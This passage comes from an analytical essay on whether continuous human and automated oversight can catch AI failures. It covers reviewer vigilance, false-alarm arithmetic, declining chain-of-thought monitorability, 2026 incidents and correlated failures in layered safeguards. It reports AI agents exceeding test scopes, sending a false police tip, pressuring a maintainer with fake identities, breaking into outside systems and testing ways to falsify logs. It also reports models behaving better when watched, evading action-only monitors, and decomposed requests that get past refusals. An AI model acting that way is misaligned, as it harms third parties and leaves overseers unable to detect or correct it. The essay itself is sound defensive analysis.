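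A generator is also a poor analogy because attackers look for faults. Power cuts happen regardless of the generator's condition, so a generator that is out of action 5% of the time has a 5% chance of failing when the power goes off. Someone who tries to get past a filter every day will find almost any fault that lasts longer than a day. Over ten years, the chance of at least one fault is 63% whether the host tests yearly or monthly. Testing monthly instead of yearly shortens the average fault from six months to about two weeks, but an attacker may need only an afternoon to exploit it.

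Attackers also make faults more common, because they find weaknesses that nobody would have come across by accident. Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will usually work on all of them, whereas two generators rarely break down on the same day.

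## Whether people and monitors can keep up

People who watch machines get tired, defer to the machines and lose the skills they would need to take over. They can therefore miss faults like these, which supporters of continuous oversight expect them to notice. Monitoring programs don't get tired, but they depend on properties of AI models that are already changing.

### What watching does to people

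The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both badly. They can't pay attention for long to a display where little happens, and taking over during a fault demands unusual skill from someone who has had little recent practice. If the company installed the machine because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator also can't check its decisions as it makes them.

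The classic evidence on attention comes from work for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search before they began to miss things. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to report each jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

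People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who almost never find anything give up sooner.

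A reliable machine can also make its supervisor less watchful. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this in a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught 82% when the system's reliability kept changing and only 33% when it stayed constant. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Someone who supervises a coding agent while answering email is much more like the volunteers who had several tasks.

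When a machine gives advice, people tend to follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse with wrong suggestions, falling from 82% to about 46%. That group had only five people, so the exact size of the benefit from experience is uncertain.

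Training people about AI doesn't seem to stop them from relying on it too much. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. Doctors who saw only correct recommendations scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw errors in half the cases scored about 73%. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to stay aware of this tendency, but these doctors were presumably more aware of it than most people.

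Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to spot a mistake. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because these specialists had performed the task thousands of times.

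The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that supervisors' hands-on knowledge will go out of date much faster with AI than with earlier machines, as models overtake the people supervising them. In 2023, the best system solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a benchmark of real software faults. Leading systems now solve well over 90% of a checked subset. The article is an opinion piece, however, and people have long supervised specialists who know more than they do. A hospital manager who can't perform surgery can still check infection rates. This kind of supervision works when results are easy to measure, but it takes much longer when they aren't.

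Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, which would be a better use of their attention than approving every command. But the figures don't measure how many mistakes they let through.

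Conversations vary more than the pointer in the laboratory studies, and a reviewer can take a break without missing anything, so the figures from those studies shouldn't be applied directly to AI oversight. The general pattern, though, has turned up in many kinds of work. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at which two participants pointed out that many of the supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are not very new. Seminar participants also proposed measuring oversight directly, for example by how often overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. Few organisations that rely on human review publish such figures.

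### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Even a tireless reviewer would struggle to catch rare events, because nearly all the alarms would be false. Suppose a chat service handles ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are dangerous. An accurate automatic monitor might catch 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which nine or ten would be real.

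The chance that a given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are dangerous (one in a million), $s$ is the share of dangerous ones that the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of harmless ones that it flags. The result is just under 0.1%, or about one alarm in 1,050. The false alarms come from such an enormous number of harmless conversations that improving $s$ to 100% would hardly change this. Only a lower $f$ would.

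At five minutes each, the alarms take 834 hours a day to review. This would require almost 150 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays or illness. A typical reviewer handling 100 alarms a day would see a real case about once every two weeks.

The host could add another automatic stage, a slower and more capable model that reads only the flagged conversations. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows the result if the host also loosens the first monitor, so that it catches 99% of dangerous conversations but flags 1% of harmless ones.

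| Design | Alarms for people each day | Real cases among them | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,010 | 9.5 | 834 |
| Monitor, then a more capable model | 209 | 8.6 | 17 |
| Looser monitor, then the same model | 2,009 | 8.9 | 167 |

The extra stage cuts the human work by 98%. It also discards about one real case a day that the first monitor had caught, so over a year the software would miss roughly 530 dangerous conversations instead of 180. Loosening the first monitor recovers about one case every three days but adds 150 hours of review each day.

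Human error changes the comparison. Wolfe's team found that people missed 30% of targets when one picture in a hundred contained one, and 16% when one in ten did. If reviewers missed 30% of the real cases among 10,010 alarms, they would catch about 6.7 real cases a day. With the extra stage, one alarm in 24 is real, so they might miss around 22% and again catch about 6.7. The miss rates come from a very different task, and people might miss more than 30% when only one alarm in a thousand is real. Still, the calculation suggests that a host may lose little or nothing by letting software discard some real cases, if this makes the remaining ones common enough for people to notice.

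A host can also make real cases seem more common by planting known examples, as airports do by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. Twenty planted cases a day among the 209 alarms would raise the share of dangerous ones from 4% to about 12% and take 100 minutes to review. The host could also use them to measure how many cases reviewers miss. Without the extra stage, the host would need about 1,400 planted cases a day to reach the same share.

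Two-stage monitoring helps much less if both stages share a weakness, and an attacker who fools the cheap first monitor never has to face the expensive second one. In a LessWrong summary of the UK AI Security Institute's work, the institute's Jordan Taylor therefore recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. Human reviewers who see the model's verdict before forming an opinion may simply agree with it and so repeat its mistakes. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

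By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise during training, faster than it could vet them. Some environments have flaws that reward cheating. Automatic monitors flagged suspect ones, and a person had to judge each flag. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

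Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. These problems were far more common than one case in a million, yet the reviewers still dismissed some real ones. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce mistakes, but each flag will presumably take longer to resolve.

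### Whether models will stay readable

If people can review only a few hundred cases a day, machines have to do most of the monitoring. According to AISI, developers typically have one advanced model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. This works as long as the text contains the reasoning that matters, which isn't guaranteed.

For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that the conditions oversight depends on are likely to deteriorate unless developers intervene, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to replace what would be lost.

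Chain of thought is currently the most informative source for monitors. Current models often need to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, much as a person needs paper for long division, so a monitor can read those steps. A more capable model may need fewer written steps, which would leave the monitor less to read. Training can also make the text misleading if a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Developers try to avoid this, but in 2026 Anthropic found that faulty settings had caused it to accidentally train on the reasoning text in a fraction of runs. It has since added technical measures to make such accidents less likely.

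New designs could remove the text. A model with a latent reasoning architecture works through a problem in its internal state without converting the steps into words. Models might also store memories as lists of numbers instead of notes that people can read. Or they might keep changing their own weights between sessions, so that the model in use is no longer exactly the one the developer tested. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become the dominant design.

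They also disagreed about whether it is enough to monitor a model's actions and ignore its reasoning. A model can hardly act on the world without leaving some trace, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a company's files, are obvious in any log. But a research agent that deliberately picks a weak experiment looks much like one that made a poor choice, and only its reasoning might reveal the difference. Watching actions therefore provides a minimum level of oversight, adequate for crude harm but much weaker against subtle sabotage. Defenders can add safeguards such as blocking a suspicious action, reversing it or having the model try again.

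With twenty routes to failure, some loss of oversight is likely even if no single route is. As an illustration, if each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 88%. But the routes aren't independent, and many would weaken only one source of evidence. The ratings of likelihood and severity in *Loss of Oversight* are also judgements, made for the period before AI fully automates AI research.

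AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor's personal view is that oversight is currently "pretty decent", since monitors can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad. Sometimes the AI admits it. Faults that a model isn't aware of having are usually much harder to find.

By December, the institute had measurements as well as interviews. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They used mathematics problems to test how much a model can do without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model they tested had solved problems that would take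 such a student more than about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a competition problem is different from planning a crime. The tests also don't indicate that the model used this ability to hide anything. But monitoring written reasoning rests on the assumption that a model can't do much difficult reasoning without writing it out, and that assumption is now much weaker than it was for earlier models.

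Researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. There are no figures for how often models do this unasked in ordinary use. In a separate simulated test, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to take a forbidden action without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated attempts.

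Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The important figure is then the rate of misbehavior multiplied by the share of cases that monitors miss. If a model misbehaves ten times in a million tasks and monitors miss 10% of the cases, one case goes unseen. If a better-behaved model misbehaves five times in a million tasks but monitors miss 40% of the cases, two go unseen.

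Continuous oversight can also fail silently, because developers learn how often a model misbehaves partly from the same monitors that are meant to catch it. Suppose the true rate stays at ten in a million while the share that monitors catch falls from 90% to 60%. The developer's count then drops from nine to six per million, and misbehavior appears to have fallen by a third. AISI warns that many of the relevant properties go untracked, so some loss of oversight could pass unnoticed.

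Developers can test for this separately, by measuring how much a model achieves without written reasoning or by planting known misbehaviour for monitors to find. Taylor and colleagues also recommend keeping the most informative sources, such as chain of thought, out of training so that they remain an independent check. That might reduce performance, and a company whose rivals don't do the same would be under pressure to stop.

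### How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

Several AI developers and testers disclosed incidents in 2026 with enough detail to show how quickly people found out what their models were doing.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system | January | August | Staff were collecting records for an outside review |
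| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | Police heard on 7 October | Anthropic told them |
| Agents target real people during an AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | A monitor built for the purpose |

The false tip came from an automated exercise in which Claude had to make up small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, already marked as spam and never forwarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia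 police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though more than eleven weeks passed between the tip and the company's report.

The tip did no known harm, largely because an ordinary automatic spam filter on the receiving end caught it long before anyone at the police department knew where it came from.

It was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effect. Such cases could go unnoticed because, according to its earlier account of its security work, the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally had software review only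 a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews 5% of transcripts (an invented figure), it has a 95% chance of missing any single incident, however good the review is.

The institute's own incident developed faster and was more serious. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. Testers had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

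The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came up to three days after the activity began, and an agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take about 26,000 in that time. The alert also depended on one conspicuous sign in the network traffic, and an agent that did not produce it might have continued for longer.

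AISI attributes the delay to having no monitor built to watch the exercise while it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The failure came from arrangements that suited an older generation of models, rather than from tiredness, deference or inattention. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for overseeing the most advanced systems.

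People prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer of an open-source project refused to approve an agent's malicious code, despite pressure from fake identities the agent had created. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. These people had no part in the exercise and hadn't agreed to oversee it.

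Both organisations have since moved towards faster, automatic oversight. Anthropic built a classifier that acts when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that by the time of Anthropic's October disclosures, the company had also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, that the institute had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls and could resume most of its testing.

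Defenders of continuous oversight can fairly reply that the public knows about these incidents because the organisations kept records. AISI's alarm led staff to one run, and they found the rest by reviewing all 122. Anthropic still had the transcripts of a January break-in seven months later, and discovered it while preparing them for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. If the same model had done this on a stranger's computer, its developer would have had no records to search. Taylor and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

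The reply shows that oversight lets people learn from failures, but not that it stops those failures in time. It also doesn't establish how many incidents in the records remain undiscovered. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search of its records. At five minutes per transcript, human readers would have needed about 380 working years, so there was no realistic alternative to using a model. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like.

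## Which threats each kind of protection can handle

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unreported for weeks without any known harm, whereas an agent that deletes a company's only copy of a database does all its damage in seconds. Three questions help predict which kinds of protection can handle a threat.

- Can anyone who would act see the problem?
- Is there time to act?
- Can anyone undo the harm?

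Continuous oversight can work even when preventive safeguards are weak, as long as people who would act can see the problem, respond in time and undo the harm. If they can see the problem but can't respond quickly enough, the host needs automatic safeguards. If the harm would be permanent, a safeguard has to act beforehand, such as by withholding an ability from the AI, blocking the action or requiring a person's approval. If nobody who would act can see the problem, only unattended safeguards are left.

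Overseers need to understand a problem as well as notice it. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody understood what this meant until security monitoring triggered a wider investigation on 19 July, after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Threat models often sort dangers by who intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plan for more advanced systems, distinguishes four kinds of risk. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen without anyone intending harm, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Intent matters because it determines whether anyone is trying to get round the safeguards. But the developer can see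 what the user of a hosted model does, and can't see what someone with the same plan does after downloading the weights.

### Misusers and mistaken agents

Someone who asks a hosted model for harmful help on impulse will often give up after a refusal or two. A classifier catches many of the requests the model would have answered, and staff can ban people who persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that such protection is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The evidence here comes from a red team, people the developer pays to attack the system. They must be more competent on average than individual novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums if they succeed. If the red team has difficulty getting past the safeguards, novices should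 have even more difficulty.

This reasoning doesn't extend to determined experts, because no developer can hire a red team more capable than every possible attacker. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser detection thresholds. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested, so it is safest to assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past the refusals and the classifiers. The outcome then depends on whether staff shut the attacker out before they get all the answers they need for their project. The safety case also estimates an upper limit on the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, which helps the developer judge whether it would have time to respond.

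A developer can't see or control what someone does with open weights, so the answer to all three questions is no. The most durable protection left is the model's lack of the relevant knowledge. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a safeguard attackers can easily reverse may give developers unjustified confidence and so lead to releases that the evidence doesn't support.

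An agent that oversteps its task by mistake has no reason to hide what it did, but even someone who notices immediately may be unable to undo it. Lu and Bengio retell an Australian case in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user hadn't asked for this and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but the agent couldn't restore the booking.

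The harm there was trivial, but an agent with access to medical records could make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, through testing, gradual release, and software that checks an action before the agent takes it. They also advise keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes.

| Threat | Visible, time to act, reversible? | Unattended protection | Automatic safeguards | Continuous oversight | What fails first, and why |
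|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser of a hosted model | Usually visible, usually time; not reversible, but one answer rarely does much | Refusals stop most attempts | Classifiers stop many of the rest | Staff ban people who persist | The refusal, on phrasing unlike its training |
| Determined misuser of a hosted model | Often visible; time if the project needs many answers; not reversible | Refusals slow the attacker, missing knowledge does more | Classifiers can add hours of expert work | Staff ban, investigate and repair | The refusal, then the classifier, because the attacker keeps trying |
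| Person holding open weights | No to all three | Missing knowledge and tamper resistance raise the cost | None unless the holder installs them | None by the developer | Everything on the host's servers, because it isn't in the download |
| Agent that oversteps by mistake | Visible in logs; seconds to hours; depends on the action | Training makes mistakes rarer | Permission limits and checks block many bad actions | People approve irreversible steps and repair damage | Human attention, because agents act faster than people read |
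| Misaligned agent that behaves better when watched | Uncertain; uncertain; depends on the action | Training may remove the fault, but tests can't confirm it | Access limits apply whatever the agent intends | Hidden checks can catch repeated misconduct | The test before release, because the agent may recognise it |
| Harm split across requests or accounts | Visible only in combination; often days or weeks; partly reversible | Refusals do little, missing knowledge helps with rare facts | Screening whole histories works better than single requests | Investigators can link accounts | The check on single requests, because each looks harmless |
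| Careless, malicious or absent operator | Visible mainly to outsiders; rarely time; rarely reversible | Helps if the operator is careless or gone | Off if the operator neglects or disables it | Only outsiders can provide it | Oversight, because the person responsible for it is the problem |

### Harm split across many requests

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had earlier asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that a harmful project may consist largely of requests that no sensible filter would refuse. It also cites a fraud in which people applying for jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

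To measure the problem, Brown's team wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models can't answer. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. An attacker who gave the model only harmless-looking parts of each question got 50.6% right, compared with 18.7% for the best of the more familiar attacks. The gap is large, though some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

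Monitors also performed poorly at telling the harmful fragments from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard safety classifier scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, though few real defenders would have such examples. Having a larger model judge each user's most suspicious requests together, up to 30 at a time, raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86.

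A score of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless user 86% of the time. On a service with a million harmless users, an average of 140,000 would look more suspicious than a given attacker. The real number should be much lower, because the harmless users in this test were also asking about sensitive biology. But the method did worse when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

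Monitoring for patterns across a user's requests also works only if the company can link all of them. Song and colleagues list multiple accounts among the ways people evade monitoring, and OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Someone who divides a project between several companies is even harder to catch, because no single company has the whole record. Stricter identity checks and information sharing between companies would help, but they would further reduce privacy.

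Filtering training data has an advantage when a user splits a question into parts, because splitting it doesn't give the model facts it never learned. Filtering does much less against fraud or hacking, which rely mostly on ordinary skills. For those, the best hope is that long projects leave time for an investigator to step in. One who reads the stored requests in the third week may still be able to stop what the software missed in the first two.

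Harm can also build up across conversations without anyone planning it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. They point out that developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, but some of the most severe harm develops gradually.

### An agent that behaves better when watched

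Shah and colleagues plan two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. The second, in case training fails, is for the host to treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

The published safety case for misuse leaves this threat out. It assumes that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own, and that a rare fault in its behaviour is unlikely to coincide with an attempt to misuse it. Those were fair assumptions about a chat assistant in 2025, but not about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

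Experiments have had mixed results on whether models behave better when they recognise a test, so developers can't assume that test results are too optimistic. But if a particular agent does behave better when watched, its good record is weak evidence of how it will act when unobserved.

Access limits are useful because they don't depend on what the agent intends. An agent without access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, whether or not it thinks someone is watching. The protection fails if the agent can get around the limits, as OpenAI's agents did through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software.

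Monitoring is most informative when the agent can't tell it is happening. Lu and Bengio propose sending copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel to a separate monitor, which changes nothing the agent can observe. Suppose a host secretly checks a random 20% of tasks and catches 90% of the misconduct in them. An agent that misbehaves once has an 82% chance of escaping notice. If it misbehaves on ten tasks, its chance of escaping every time is $0.82^{10}$, or about 14%. Hidden checks are therefore a reasonable defence against repeated misconduct, but they protect poorly against a single disastrous act.

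This calculation assumes that the agent can't guess which tasks the host will check, that every act is equally easy to detect, and that the records are accurate. About 7% of the OpenAI agents that investigators examined had tested, on a small scale, a way to falsify their activity logs, so the host needs to keep its records where the agent can't alter them.

### When the operator is the problem

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent, so a developer who wants the harm fits neither category. This gap is serious because continuous oversight depends on someone being willing to use it. But the gap is perhaps natural in a plan written by a developer, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that their categories are exhaustive.

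The best argument for unattended protection is that some operators are careless. They mean no harm, but they don't install classifiers or read alerts. Built-in safeguards work without any action from them. These safeguards can be weak, as the tests of DeepSeek's R1 showed, but they are better than no protection.

An operator may also disappear. If a company goes bankrupt, its chatbot will stop answering once nobody pays for the servers, but an agent with its own accounts and prepaid computing could carry on for weeks with nobody reading its alerts. A host can stop such an agent by making its passwords expire unless a person renews them. However, Song and colleagues note that a system doing a critical job, such as driving, may need to hand it over to something else before it can safely shut down.

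A malicious operator can see any misuse but has no wish to stop it. An operator who holds the weights can remove both the classifiers and the refusals, and a malicious developer also decides what to filter. The remaining checks come from regulators, companies that rent out computing power, and employees who report wrongdoing. Song and colleagues describe mechanisms built into chips that could show a computing provider who is running what, or block jobs that fail an authentication check. The main obstacle is still engineering. These mechanisms would probably work better against huge projects in data centres than against a small model on someone's own computer.

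Outsiders may know least about the most capable systems. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often use their newest models internally first, and the public knows far less about how they make that decision than about their public releases. Some researchers suspect companies largely lack formal rules for such decisions.

### What extra layers add

Every safeguard in the table fails against something, so the usual advice is to combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains that how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in only one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten, the same as a single safeguard, if they always failed in the same cases.

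Real safeguards lie somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate where with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each component's failures into those that happen independently and those from a common cause, which disables every component at once. Applied to $n$ safeguards that each miss a share $p$ of harmful cases, the share that gets past all of them is roughly

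$$P = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n$$

where $\beta$ is the share of each safeguard's misses that come from the common cause. For three layers that each miss 10%, with a tenth of those misses from a common cause, this gives

$$P = 0.1 \times 0.1 + (0.9 \times 0.1)^3 = 0.01 + 0.0007 \approx 1.1\%$$

The table shows the share of harmful cases that gets past every layer. That share would be 0.1% for three fully independent layers, and a modest overlap makes it about ten times larger.

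| Layers, each missing 10% | No common cause | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Four | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With β at 10%, a fourth layer would barely reduce the miss rate, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the common cause. Halving β to 5% would help far more, cutting the three-layer miss rate to about 0.6%.

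Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, report that a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 puts β between 1% and 10% for sensors, and that an older checklist goes up to 30% for the worst designs. The slides also report criticism that the scores behind the IEC figures seem somewhat arbitrary. The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that risk assessments for nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models and still count common causes as important contributors to risk. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor approach to software in digital control systems.

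A common cause needs something that links the components, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. AI safeguards have many such links.

- A monitor built from the same model it watches may overlook the same things that model does.
- A refusal and a classifier that learned from one written list share any gap in the list.
- Two monitors that both read the chain of thought lose their evidence together if the model stops writing its reasoning down.
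- One decision can remove several layers, as the plan for the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise did.
- Theft of the weights removes every safeguard on the host's servers at once.

Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained on its monitor's verdicts may learn to hide its misconduct.

Buying the monitor from another company may only partly prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or underlying architecture, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better monitors should therefore miss less, but they may have a growing share of their remaining mistakes in common.

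Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a mixed pair helps. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. This is comparable to two monitors both passing a harmful case. The rate depends on each model's error rate, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

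$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences between individual pairs were much larger than the effect of mixing families.

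An example with two monitors that each miss 10% of cases shows why. Both would miss 4.2% of cases at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, compared with 1% if they were independent. Keeping the same model family but halving one monitor's miss rate would lower the joint miss rate to 2.9%, if the correlation stayed at 0.36. A host may therefore gain more from a better second monitor than from one in a different family. In the beta-factor model, a joint miss rate of 3.3% corresponds to a β of about 28%, so the 10% used in the three-layer example may be optimistic when every layer is a language model. However, these correlations come from judging fixed claims, which is simpler than watching an agent, and they could be higher or lower in real monitoring.

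Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning a model against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training. Three methods that fit easily into current practice, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, were vulnerable to the same five conditions. The family of methods that includes circuit breaking was vulnerable to only two, both among those five. These results are Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements. They left monitoring out of the comparison, but consider it promising as an extra layer because it works so differently.

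Combining different kinds of safeguards should protect more than using several versions of one kind. Removing a dangerous ability from a model, limiting its access and having a person investigate are less likely to fail for the same reason than three classifiers are. People can share blind spots too, so Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the staff who build the safeguards.

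A host can also directly measure how often all the layers miss the same attack, by planting harmful test cases and counting how many get through. If none of about 3,000 cases got through, the host could be 95% confident that the joint miss rate was below 0.1%. If the true rate were 1.1%, around 32 would get through. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack that someone had thought to plant.
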